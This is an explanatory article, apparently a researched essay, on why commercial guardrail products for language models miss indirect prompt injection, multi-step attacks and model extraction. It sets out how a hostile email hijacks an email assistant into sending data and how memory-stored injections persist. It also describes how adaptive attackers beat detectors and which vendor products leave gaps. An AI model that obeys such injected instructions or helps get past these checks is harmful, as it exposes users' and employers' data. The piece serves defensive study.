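# Why commercial AI security products miss indirect prompt injection, multi-step attacks and model extraction

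## The attacks and the products sold against them

A large language model receives instructions in the same ordinary language as the material it processes, so anyone who can get text in front of it can try to redirect it. Companies have built such models into mail programs, customer-service chats and coding tools. Guardrail products are sold to counter these attacks. They are separate from the model, and they inspect prompts, retrieved content, outputs or tool calls and flag or block what looks like an attack. In August 2024, Palit and Woods searched the market for *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) and found 13 such tools, nine proprietary and four open source. The makers of all 13 claimed to detect prompt injection. The tools appear to protect less consistently against instructions hidden in retrieved content, attacks spread over several steps, and the copying of a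 model through its own answers. Much of this is explained by which text reaches the product and when.

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would obey a command inside the passage instead of translating it. The next day Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and traced it to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string. He compared it to SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Database programmers solved that by passing commands and data separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. By then Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, had given the first systematic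 account of a worse variant, in which the command arrives in content that the user didn't write.

### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in her mail program what a supplier wants done about an overdue invoice. The request goes through these stages:

1. **Developer's instructions.** The company that built the assistant wrote a text in advance that tells the model what its job is and which tools it has. The employee does not see this text.
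2. **User's question.** The application adds what the employee typed.
3. **Retrieved emails.** A search component picks the messages in her mailbox that best match the question, perhaps ten of them, and the application adds those too.
4. **Model.** The model processes all of this as one stretch of text.
5. **Tool call.** The model may produce a structured request, for instance to send an email with a given recipient and body. Ordinary program code carries the request out and returns the result to the model. A model that acts through tools in this way is an agent.
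6. **Answer.** The employee reads a reply in plain prose.

The problem starts at the model stage. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) states that the model has no mechanism at run time for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) invited the public to attack a replica of such an assistant that had a synthetic mailbox, a tool for sending email and several detectors. An attack succeeded only if the search component retrieved the attacker's email, the detector failed to flag it, and the model then called the tool with the required recipient and content.

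### Where a product can sit

A guardrail product could inspect the employee's question, the emails, the tool call, the tool's result or the answer. Which of these it receives depends on how the buyer installs it.

A gateway sits on the network path. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* scores prompts in the requests that arrive at a web application. These requests arrive before the application searches the mailbox, so they don't contain the supplier's emails. Ahmed and colleagues make the general point that filters on user input cannot inspect retrieved documents. A gateway between the application and the model does better because the emails pass through it, but much still depends on what it forwards to the detector. The open-source gateway Apache APISIX has a plugin for Lakera Guard, a detector now sold as Check Point AI Guardrails. The plugin releases a model response unscanned if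 it consists only of a tool call, and it does not send the arguments of tool calls to the detector. The detector can handle more than this, since Check Point's *API Overview* lists attacks arriving through tool responses and tool descriptions among those it screens for. An email assistant behind this plugin would have its prose answers checked, but not the recipient or text of an outgoing email.

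A software library gives the developer more control. LLM Guard, an open-source Python library in Palit and Woods's survey, runs inside the application, so a developer can apply it to each email separately. But it covers only the places where someone has written a call to it. Lasso Security's product was the only browser extension among the 13. An extension runs on the employee's own machine, so it is suited to checking what she types and reads in a web page, but it normally can't inspect a mailbox search that happens on a server.

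The easiest form to adopt is a setting in a cloud service the company already uses. Microsoft builds Prompt Shields into the content filters of its Azure OpenAI service, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes templates that let an administrator choose which filters to apply to prompts and responses and how strict they should be.

Agents add more places that need a check. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) lists the links between agents and outside data, internal data, models, and other agents.

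### Five attacks on the same assistant

**Direct prompt injection** is text typed by the user that tries to override the developer's instructions. For example, a user may try to make an assistant recite instructions that the developer told it to keep confidential. The injured party is usually the company that runs the assistant. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users were using direct injection to make a recruitment startup's automated account publish absurd and threatening replies under the company's name. One message may contain all the evidence a product needs to detect the attack, and user input is what every form of guardrail product is best placed to inspect.

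A **jailbreak** tries to get past the model's safety training. The user asks for something the training forbids, such as a threatening letter, but presents the request as fiction or role-play. The letter harms whoever receives it, as well as the reputation of the company and of the provider, the firm that runs the model and sells access to it. A product can look for evidence in both the request and the answer, since a threatening letter is recognisable however the request was worded.

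Vendors distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection differently. Microsoft counts jailbreak attempts as direct prompt injection, while Google Cloud defines the two separately but covers them with a single filter. Palit and Woods separate them by the attacker's goal. A buyer who reads "prompt injection" on a product page therefore has to ask what the phrase includes.

**Indirect prompt injection** requires no access to the assistant. An outsider sends the employee an email containing instructions for the model. When she later asks an innocent question, the search component retrieves that email along with nine others, and the model follows the instructions. In the hardest level of the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, the user asked about a quarterly budget, and the attacker's email had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from a different message. The attacker is a third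 party, and the victims are the user and her employer. Microsoft's Prompt Shields also separates attacks by users from attacks by third parties, with one shield for prompts and another for documents and emails.

The hostile email may resemble normal business mail, which often contains instructions ("please send the confirmation to our accountant"). To recognise the attack with any confidence, a product would need to compare the email, the employee's question and the proposed tool call, because the sign of an attack is that she asked for a summary and the assistant is about to send a message. Greshake and colleagues observed an early case of a check that covered only one input. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, stopped a session when the user typed a jailbreak, but the model complied when the same kind of text reached it through a web page.

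A **multi-step attack** has a harmful purpose that is visible only across several messages, sessions, accounts or agent actions. Greshake and colleagues gave a mock assistant a simple long-term memory and used an injection to make it store part of the attack there. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which put it back under the attacker's control. An attack can also consist entirely of typed questions. Somebody with a stolen login might ask on Monday who approves payments, on Wednesday for the finance director's recent emails, and on Friday for a short note in the same tone. The attacker can be a user or an outsider, and the attack usually harms the company or its staff. A product would need a record that links these events, but many products don't keep one. Google Cloud, for example, states that Model Armor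 inspects each prompt and response separately and does not track conversation history.

**Model extraction** means reproducing a model's abilities or parameters by querying it and using the answers. A rival opens accounts with the assistant, or with the provider behind it, submits many ordinary emails for summary and reply, and stores the answers. Training another model on those answers without permission is called adversarial distillation. (Coaxing out the developer's instructions, which vendors list as "prompt leakage", is a form of prompt injection and copies nothing of the model itself.) Extraction leaves users' mailboxes unharmed but hurts the provider, since a competitor cheaply obtains what the provider spent heavily to build. The company running the assistant may not notice, because the rival looks like a good customer.

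Each of those queries can be harmless in content, so scoring texts one at a time, however carefully, may not reveal the copying. The useful evidence is volume, repetition and links between accounts over weeks, and the provider holds most of it. Palit and Woods mention extraction among the attacks that language models share with older machine-learning systems, but their comparison of what the 13 tools offer has no entry for it.

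### From a text to a score to a decision

These products recognise attacks with a detector, a classifier that gives a piece of text a risk score. In the common design, a vendor collects texts labelled as attacks or as harmless and trains a small language model on them. The detector splits a new text into tokens (about four characters each, by Google Cloud's estimate), converts them into a list of numbers that represents the whole text, and computes from that list a single score $s$, often between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until texts like the labelled attacks score high. A high score therefore means that the text resembles known attacks, and the sender's intention affects the score only as far as it shows in the wording. Detectors are small because, as Red Hat points out, the check has to finish before the main model can answer, and a detector as powerful as that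 model would make every request slower and more expensive.

Vigil, an open-source tool, also checks whether a text is similar to any in a stored collection of attacks. Another option is an LLM judge, a general-purpose model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it processes the emails. A company that rents its model from a provider normally has no access to that activity.

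Turning a score $s$ into a decision requires a threshold $t$ and a rule, typically "flag if $s \geq t$". Cloudflare's scale runs the other way, from 1 to 99 with low scores for likely attacks, so it is the low scores that get flagged. The company gives 20, 30 and 50 as example thresholds. A prompt that scores 25 passes at a threshold of 20 but is flagged at 30 or 50. Cloudflare concedes that a creative-writing request may look much like an injection, so a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work.

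Vendors start their customers at different points on that trade-off. Check Point's *Guard Results API Endpoint* returns one of five confidence levels, from "confident" to "unlikely", and leaves the decision to a separate policy. According to Check Point's *Policies*, the default is the strictest of four settings, labelled "paranoid", and customers should adjust it if they want to avoid many false alarms. Google Cloud recommends that customers begin with a high or medium threshold for prompt injection to keep false alarms down. So two products on their initial settings may differ in what they catch even if their detectors are equally good.

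An attack can also succeed after a product detects it, because flagging text is separate from blocking it. When text is flagged, an application can stop it, ask the user to confirm, or only log it. Google Cloud and Check Point both offer a mode that records detections and lets everything through, and Google Cloud and Cloudflare advise customers to start by logging while they tune the settings.

### Counting hits and false alarms

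Three measures describe how well a detector separates attacks from ordinary text. Take an invented day on which 10,000 emails pass through the assistant, 100 of them attacks:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack emails | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All emails | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags: 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Six alarms in seven are false, although a 5% false positive rate sounds modest. (Abdelnabi and colleagues set the classifiers in their contest to stay below that figure.)

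Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, so a precision figure in a test report is easy to misread. In the benchmark Palit and Woods assembled, 75.8% of the prompts were malicious. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, a general-purpose model they tested as a detector, wrongly flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts but still reached 87% precision because so few of the prompts were harmless. If one message in a hundred were an attack, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 2%.

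Attack success rate needs similar care because researchers define success differently. For Palit and Woods, an attack succeeds if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the rate is one minus recall. Abdelnabi and colleagues also require the model to do what the attacker wants. An email that evades the detector but doesn't get the model to comply therefore counts as a success only under Palit and Woods's definition.

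Recall also describes a single attempt, but an adaptive attacker, one who knows that a defence is present and adjusts to it, makes many. If a detector flagged each reworded email with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten would pass would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 89%. Real attempts are not independent. Rewordings of one bad idea tend to fail together, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, but learning from each failure raises it. The 839 participants in the email contest knew which defences they faced, received feedback on every entry and faced no penalty for failing. They submitted 461,640 attempts, an average of about 550 each.

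## What the products claim to cover and what tests of them found

Almost all vendors claim to stop typed attacks. Palit and Woods compared 13 tools using websites, documentation and marketing brochures, though for some proprietary tools they had little more than press releases. Vendors claimed that all 13 tools detect prompt injection and that 11 also detect jailbreaks. Palit and Woods found no information on whether the other two, Arthur's firewall and Lasso's browser extension, detect jailbreaks.

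Palit and Woods's comparison has entries for malware generation, denial of service and logging, but none for indirect prompt injection, multi-step attacks or model extraction. This is weak evidence about the products, because Palit and Woods chose which features to compare. Lakera already claimed to defend against indirect injection at the time, but the comparison has no entry for it. The large cloud companies have since made the same claim. They claim much less about multi-step attacks and say almost nothing about extraction in their documentation.

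### A catalogue of 239 products

Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix* divides the defence of AI systems into a grid. Its eight rows are things a company might need to protect, such as the model, its training data or an agent's credentials. Its six columns are the security functions in a widely used US government framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Zeltser and Yu also keep a catalogue that places commercial products on the grid, 239 of them by Zeltser's count. Almost half cover one cell, the protection of "runtime AI data", and more than a quarter of the 48 cells are empty.

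Most guardrail products belong in the cell for runtime AI data, which is too broad to show how many of them handle indirect injection. It includes users' prompts, retrieved content and agents' memory, so a filter for typed prompts and a scanner for incoming emails both count as covering it.

Model extraction belongs to a different row of the catalogue, the one for the model itself, which records 116 claims of coverage. Those claims include firewalls for models, protection of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and monitoring for unexpected changes, so the count doesn't show how many products look for copying. Zeltser describes a cluster of products that scan model files for tampering and keep an inventory of which models run where. A company can use such a scanner without detecting that a rival is collecting its model's answers.

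The catalogue also lists few products that help after a missed attack. Only nine cover any kind of response, and two cover recovery. For the email assistant, response would include ending the session and isolating the hostile message so that the search component can't retrieve it again. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for response and recovery products and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. Yu attributed a similar imbalance in ordinary computer security to response and recovery depending more on people than on technology, which leaves less to sell.

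All these numbers count what vendors offer. Zeltser says he and Yu use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. Such checks can show that a feature exists, but not how many attacks it catches. The counts are also generous, since about a third of the recorded claims concern something other than the product's main purpose.

### What vendors document in 2026

The table below gives more detail, drawn from the documentation of individual products. "Claimed" means the vendor says the product performs the check. "Not documented" means the vendor's description of its attack detection doesn't mention the check, which doesn't prove that the product lacks it. "Not checked" is not evidence either way.

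The last column shows whether each test was independent or run by a competitor. Palit and Woods are academics at the University of Edinburgh. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three of these products with DKnownAI Guard, which their company makes.

| Product | Direct attacks | Retrieved content | Whole conversations | Extraction | Tested by |
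|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Claimed | Claimed | Not documented | Not documented | Palit and Woods (independent); Li and colleagues (competitor) |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon Web Services) | Claimed | Claimed, with extra set-up | Not documented | Not documented | Li and colleagues (competitor) |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Claimed | Claimed | Vendor states that it does not track them | Not documented | Neither |
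| Lakera Guard (Check Point) | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed in part | Not documented | Palit and Woods (independent); Li and colleagues (competitor) |
| Prisma AIRS (Palo Alto Networks) | Claimed | Claimed | Not checked | Not checked | Neither |
| Cisco AI Defense; HiddenLayer | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Neither |

The products require different amounts of work from the customer to check retrieved content, even though their entries for it look alike. Microsoft offers to scan user input and tool responses for hidden instructions, and whoever configures the product selects which to scan. When an application pastes documents into the prompt, Microsoft asks the developer to put markers around them and checks the marked text for indirect attacks. If the developer of the email assistant forgot the markers, the ten emails would reach the model without that check.

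Amazon Web Services (AWS) built its filter around what users type. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, whether jailbreaks, injections or attempts to extract confidential information. AWS notes that these attacks can resemble the developer's own text. A bank's instructions might tell the model that it is a banking assistant, just as an attacker might tell it that it is a chemistry expert. The developer therefore has to tag the user's part of the prompt so that the filter doesn't flag the bank's instructions. For two of the methods of calling a model, the filter doesn't detect prompt attacks at all if the tags are missing.

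AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* says that a guardrail attached to the model does not cover an agent's tool calls or the data they fetch. AWS provides sample code for additional checks on incoming messages, on the contents of a tool call before it runs, and on whatever the tool returns, but developers have to install these checks themselves.

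The last of these may miss prompt attacks, because the sample submits tool results under the guardrail's policies for outputs, while AWS's example configuration of the prompt-attack filter sets a strength only for inputs. A developer who copied both would be wise to test whether a hostile email in a tool result triggers the filter. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced an easier option. Customers can now run the checks at a gateway outside the agent's code, on the results of the agent's actions and on what it sends to tools, models and other agents.

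Palo Alto Networks makes the broadest claims. Its datasheet *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime Security* lists both direct and indirect injection, and in *AI Runtime Security* the company promises detection in prompts, responses, tool calls and exchanges between agents.

Lakera documents its checks in the most detail. Its *Screening Agent Conversations* describes separate checks on the user's input, the model's answer, the tool call, the tool's response and the tool descriptions. One detector, Dangerous Deviation, compares a proposed tool call with the user's request and the developer's instructions. In Lakera's example, a customer asks about an order's status and the agent prepares to send customer records to an outside address. The detector flags that call because it could leak data and nobody asked for it, but allows calls that are merely off-topic.

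This is close to what the email assistant needs, since one sign of an injected email is that the assistant starts to send a message when the employee asked only for a summary. To use the detector, the developer has to submit the conversation so far with each request and should include the tool descriptions, and an administrator has to switch the detector on for tool calls. It is unclear how well the detector works, since Palit and Woods tested prompts in 2024, and Li and colleagues counted only Lakera's detectors for prompt attacks and harmful content.

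Lakera also comes closest to covering whole conversations. Its product raises alarms only about the latest exchange, but some of its detectors use earlier messages as context, provided the application submits them. Lakera doesn't describe any check that would connect one employee's questions across three separate sessions or link several accounts belonging to one attacker.

The cloud companies offer less against multi-turn attacks. Microsoft lists "conversation mockup" among the attacks it recognises, but that is a fake dialogue pasted into a single message. Google's product has no memory of earlier messages. Google Cloud discards the text as soon as the analysis is complete, unless the customer turns on logging, and presents this as protection for users' privacy. AWS advises customers to keep their own collections of multi-turn attacks and test their systems against them.

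At least one customer found this insufficient. Parloa, which sells conversational agents to businesses, uses Microsoft's content filters before and after every model call. According to Parloa's *Inside Conversation Defense*, these filters catch what is visible in a single message, so the company added a guard model that reads the full conversation at every turn. Parloa is promoting its own product, but its account fits Microsoft's documentation.

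None of the four vendors marked "not documented" in the extraction column describes a detector for model extraction. Some of their features sound related. AWS's filter for "prompt leakage" protects the developer's instructions, and Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* lists denial of service, in which an attacker tries to overload a model. Neither would stop a rival who sends ordinary questions at a modest rate. Model providers have their own defences against copying, but a company cannot buy these to protect its assistant.

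### Tests of typed attacks

Palit and Woods could test only seven of the 13 tools, because most proprietary vendors did not give them access. The seven included Lakera Guard and Microsoft's product, then called Azure Prompt Shield. The test set contained 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts, some of which were deliberately worded like attacks. As targets, they invented four applications: a French translator, a personal-finance chatbot, a tool that turns questions into database queries and a general chatbot.

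The attacks came from four sources. Palit and Woods wrote some by hand. HouYi, an automated attack generator, produced injections tailored to each application. Garak, a tool that probes models for known weaknesses, supplied mostly jailbreaks, and PromptMap supplied a mixture that included indirect injections. The number of attacks from each source can be inferred from the published percentages. Each detector received the prompts alone, then again with the application's instructions in front.

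| | Lakera Guard, prompt alone | Lakera Guard, with instructions | Azure Prompt Shield, prompt alone | Azure Prompt Shield, with instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall, all 379 attacks | 50.1% | 70.9% | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| False positive rate, 121 harmless prompts | 5.7% | 14.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Missed, of 81 written by hand | 67% | 32% | 73% | 67% |
| Missed, of 121 from HouYi | 22% | 11% | 54% | 56% |
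| Missed, of 118 from Garak | 42% | 0% | 46% | 12% |
| Missed, of 59 from PromptMap | 86% | 83% | 93% | 88% |

The two products missed between 29% and 64% of a test set made up mostly of typed attacks, which every vendor claims to detect. So, at least in products from about 2024, wide claimed coverage went together with a low catch rate.

Placing the application's instructions in front of the prompt helped both products find attacks, but also raised Lakera Guard's false alarms from 7 to 17 of the 121 harmless prompts. One possible reason is that developers' instructions look like attacks, as AWS warns, but Palit and Woods did not test this.

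The PromptMap row is the closest the study comes to a result on indirect injection, and the results are poor. When Azure Prompt Shield received the prompts alone, it flagged 4 of the 59 attacks (6.8%) and 6.6% of the harmless prompts, so for this source an alarm gave almost no information about whether a prompt was an attack. Lakera Guard did a little better on the prompts alone, flagging 14% of the attacks and about 6% of the harmless prompts, but with the instructions added it flagged 17% of the attacks and 14% of the harmless prompts.

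Still, these figures don't show that the products fail on indirect injection. Besides indirect injections, the PromptMap set included instructions to browse the web, deliberately misspelt commands and basic direct injections, and Palit and Woods report no separate results for each type. The detectors also received every attack as a prompt. No search component retrieved a hostile email, and no agent had a tool to misuse. With only 59 prompts, wording a few differently could have changed the percentages noticeably.

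The breakdown by attack source also does not match the overall results. Palit and Woods report that ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, their general-purpose comparison model, caught 98.9% of all attacks when given the application's instructions, yet missed every attack written by hand. If 81 of the 379 attacks were written by hand, these figures cannot both be right. The mismatch is smaller for Lakera Guard, whose misses by source imply a recall of about 77% with instructions, but whose reported total is 71%. The overall results are therefore safer to rely on than the differences between sources.

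Palit and Woods repeated the test on a public collection of 662 prompts from the company Deepset. They suggest that the products did better on these prompts because the attacks were simpler and perhaps because vendors had trained on them. This is plausible for Lakera Guard, which had a recall of 71% and a false positive rate below 1%. But much of the overall improvement came from the mix of prompts. About 60% of the Deepset prompts are harmless, and a detector that rarely flags anything will classify most of those correctly. LLM Guard's accuracy, the share of all prompts it classified correctly, rose from 67% to 76% even though its recall fell from 60% to 41%.

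### A vendor's comparison of agent guardrails

Li and colleagues at Beijing Caizhi Tech set out to test guardrail products in the situations that agents face. They drew 1,018 entries from eight public datasets and had people relabel each one. The reviewers decided that a product should block 852 entries and allow 166.

| Product | Flagged, of 852 to block | Wrongly flagged, of 166 to allow |
|---|---:|---:|
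| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |

The company's own product came first on both measures, but narrowly. It flagged ten more of the 852 entries than Lakera Guard did, and it wrongly flagged one fewer of the 166 than AWS's product. The company's reviewers had decided which entries should be blocked, and a few different decisions could have changed the order.

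A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues publish only these totals. They describe two categories: threats to the agent, which include indirect injection and tool abuse, and requests for harmful content such as hate speech. They don't report separate recall for either category or for indirect injection. They describe only one of their eight datasets as covering indirect injection, and they don't state how many of the 1,018 entries came from it. If few did, a product could miss all of them and still score well.

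The scoring rule blurs the categories further. It counted an entry as blocked if any of a product's filters reacted, including filters for violence, insults or sexual content. If a message meant to hijack an agent was also abusive, a product that detected only the abuse would get credit for stopping the attack. That is reasonable if the buyer only wants to know whether the message got through, but it makes the result a poor measure of injection detection.

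The false positive rates also need care, because they would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. All eight datasets consisted of material that their creators had labelled as harmful, and the 166 allowed entries are the ones that reviewers cleared on a second look. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these are borderline cases.

Lakera Guard scored 50% or 71% in the earlier study and 95% in the later one, two years apart. It may have improved, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the attacks were different, many of the 2026 entries were requests for harmful content, and the later study counted detections by more kinds of filter. Neither study tested model extraction or attacks spread over several messages or accounts, so the evidence against the products on those attacks comes from what vendors leave out of their documentation. The two studies also leave the vendors' claims about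 indirect injection largely untested.

### Why detection of typed attacks spread first

The simplest kind of product, which takes in one text and returns one score, is suited to checking for attacks that a user types. Every chat application receives the user's message somewhere, and the vendor needs only that message from the customer. Security companies already knew how to sell this kind of product. Zeltser compares guardrail products to web application firewalls, which filter requests to a website, and to tools that check outgoing data for secrets.

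Training data was also easy to find. The Deepset collection came with labels, as did the datasets that Li and colleagues sampled. One of those datasets, Tensor Trust, came from an online game in which people wrote injections against each other, and another combines more than 30 public sources. Vendors can add examples from their own customers. Lakera advertises that its product learns from over 100,000 new adversarial samples a day, which is a marketing figure but plausibly reflects how easy such samples are to collect.

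One message and its label are enough to make a usable training example of an attack that the user types. An example of indirect injection should also include what the user asked for and what the agent could do, as in the email contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran. An example of a multi-step attack would be a whole session or several. An example of model extraction would be traffic from many accounts, and model providers hold most of that traffic.

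A new vendor did not have to train its own detector, because Meta had released one called Prompt Guard and ProtectAI, the maker of LLM Guard, had released another. Vigil includes a small classifier downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Much of the remaining work was building the software around the detector.

The products also differed in speed, which matters because the user has to wait for the checks. In Palit and Woods's test, Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds per prompt and Azure Prompt Shield took 0.35. Rebuff, an open-source tool that combines several methods, took 29 seconds, and minutes once the application's instructions were added to the prompt. Either of the faster products would add less than a second to a chatbot exchange with one check of the question and one of the answer. An agent that makes five tool calls needs twelve checks if it also screens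 every call and every result. Those checks would add more than four seconds to the task at Azure Prompt Shield's speed and nearly six minutes at 29 seconds each.

Protecting an agent also takes more setup than screening typed prompts. A company can screen prompts by changing a setting in its cloud service. To protect an agent, its developers may have to mark documents, pass along the conversation history, describe the tools and call the detector at every step. A small firm that has just added a chatbot to its website has little reason to do this, so a vendor can win its business with the simpler product.

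No study has measured how much each of these advantages contributed, so this explanation is based on how the products work and what they cost to run. It fits the order in which the claims spread. A retrieved email is also a single text, so a vendor could offer to screen it with much the same detector, provided the customer's application sent it. Detecting model extraction or attacks spread across a conversation required records that the original products did not keep.

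## Four explanations of the gaps and the remedy each implies

Each explanation would lead a company to spend its money on something different. A vendor can close some gaps by keeping records it didn't keep before, and guardrail vendors say better detectors can close the others. But some security specialists think detection can never be the main defence against injection, so the application has to limit the damage. Model providers argue that only they can notice someone copying a model. Critics of the market think vendors neglect the harder attacks because buyers can't tell a good product from a bad one.

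### Detectors are young and will catch up

The products are new. Vendors launched the nine proprietary tools in the survey by Palit and Woods within about two years. Some vendors, including Lakera, now also check retrieved content and agents' actions.

In *Lakera: Runtime Security for Agents at Scale* (Watts, 2025), a Lakera product manager describes what the company has learned from Gandalf, its public game in which players try to trick a language model. Watts says that millions of people can trick one and that ten-year-olds are very good at it. If attacks change quickly, a vendor that sees new ones every day has an advantage over a customer that sees a few a month.

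In *The Security Company of the Future Will Look Like OpenAI*, Rojas-Carulla (2025) made Lakera's case against its older rivals. Lakera now belongs to Check Point, a company known for its firewalls. He warned that buying from an established security company that has wrapped a language model in its existing product creates false confidence and delays the real work. "You don't stop a transformer with a firewall," he wrote, referring to the design behind nearly all current language models.

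Thomas Vissers of Blue41, a company that monitors agents, thinks even a good text filter checks the wrong thing. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, he describes an email assistant that sorted incoming messages by rules its user had set. An outsider's message contained a remark that changed which rule the assistant applied. The remark didn't look like an attack, so a text filter would pass it as safe. It was harmful only because of how that application worked.

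Blue41 therefore profiles each agent's normal behavior and raises an alarm at unfamiliar tool calls, changed workflows or unusual data transfers. This could suit the assistant that handles the overdue invoice, but it is less clear that profiling would have caught the attack in Vissers's own example. That assistant sorts email all day, and a message it wrongly treats as an invoice may look much like one it treats correctly.

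Some evidence suggests that detectors lack the right inputs. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post from Mozilla.ai, reports that most guardrail models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on what happens inside it. When Mozilla.ai tested several open-source models, some showed promise at detecting indirect injection, but critical gaps remained in checking the agent's tool calls. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, adds that a guardrail's position inside an agent can matter as much as its logic.

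But more context doesn't always help. When Palit and Woods put the application's instructions in front of each prompt, Lakera Guard and Azure Prompt Shield found more attacks, but LLM Guard's recall fell from 60% to 56% and its false positive rate rose from 12% to 36%. A detector probably can't use the extra text unless it is built to.

This explanation implies that buyers need a better detector and a better connection between it and their application. A buyer would choose a product that can receive the user's request, the retrieved emails and the proposed tool call, and the buyer's developers would set up the application to send all three.

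### Models don't separate instructions from data

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published a much less hopeful view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), its technical director for platforms research argues that the common comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection will get a similar fix.

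That fix works because a database processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the preceding text. David C acknowledges that researchers are working on detectors, ways of marking data, and training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. But he regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection does.

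He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that a less privileged user tricks into using them on the user's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Its designers should therefore ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to its tools, then restrict those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that enforces the same limits whatever the model has read. He recommends that a model processing text from some party have no more privileges than that party has. Where the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

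David C says that some guardrail products can reduce the risk, but he warns against lists of forbidden phrases and against any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries, and the failed calls could reveal the early ones.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a rule that is easier to apply. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, because it reads the employee's mailbox, anyone can write to her, and it can send messages. It would be useless without the mailbox or the incoming mail, but the company could restrict sending to addresses the employee has confirmed. Willison says external communication is generally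 the easiest of the three to remove.

Willison's best evidence is how companies have repaired such flaws. He lists more than a dozen cases, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. They could have used the working attacks to train a detector, but they usually limited what the application could do instead, by closing the route through which stolen data could leave.

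Willison is also deeply suspicious of vendors' percentages. He gives a failing grade to a product that catches 95% of attacks, and elsewhere to one that catches 99%, because a determined attacker will look for whatever gets through. If attempts were independent, someone who made 550, about the average in the email contest, would have a 99.6% chance ($1 - 0.99^{550}$) of getting at least one past a 99% detector, but repeated attempts don't weaken a rule about where the assistant can send mail.

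Such limits have drawbacks. Red Hat, which considers guardrails at best a safety net, describes a design in which an unprivileged model converts risky text into a few approved types of data before a privileged model acts on it. Developers have to custom-build this for each application, and the agent sometimes does its task less well because the conversion removes context. David C points to other designs, including CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. Willison concedes that published designs help developers but not users who connect tools from different sources themselves.

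This explanation accounts well for indirect injection but less well for the other gaps. Someone who uses a stolen login to question the assistant over a week is using the employee's own privileges. Limiting the assistant's tools wouldn't stop model extraction either, because the rival wants the assistant's ordinary answers.

### Only the provider sees the accounts

Model providers start from the problem of model extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Honest customers ask for the same thing, so a detector has no good basis for flagging the prompt. According to Anthropic, the purpose becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.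 Investigators can then compare request timing, payment methods and network addresses across accounts. A guardrail product at one customer's site has no access to this data for other accounts.

The provider therefore has to implement the remedy. Anthropic says it has built classifiers that detect suspicious traffic and tools that look for coordinated accounts, and that it has tightened checks on some people who open accounts. It is also developing ways to make the model's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for honest customers.

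Even a provider sees only part of the traffic. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread requests across its own service and other companies' clouds, mixed with unrelated customers' requests. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and says no company can solve the problem alone. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying models from several providers, CyberScoop reported.

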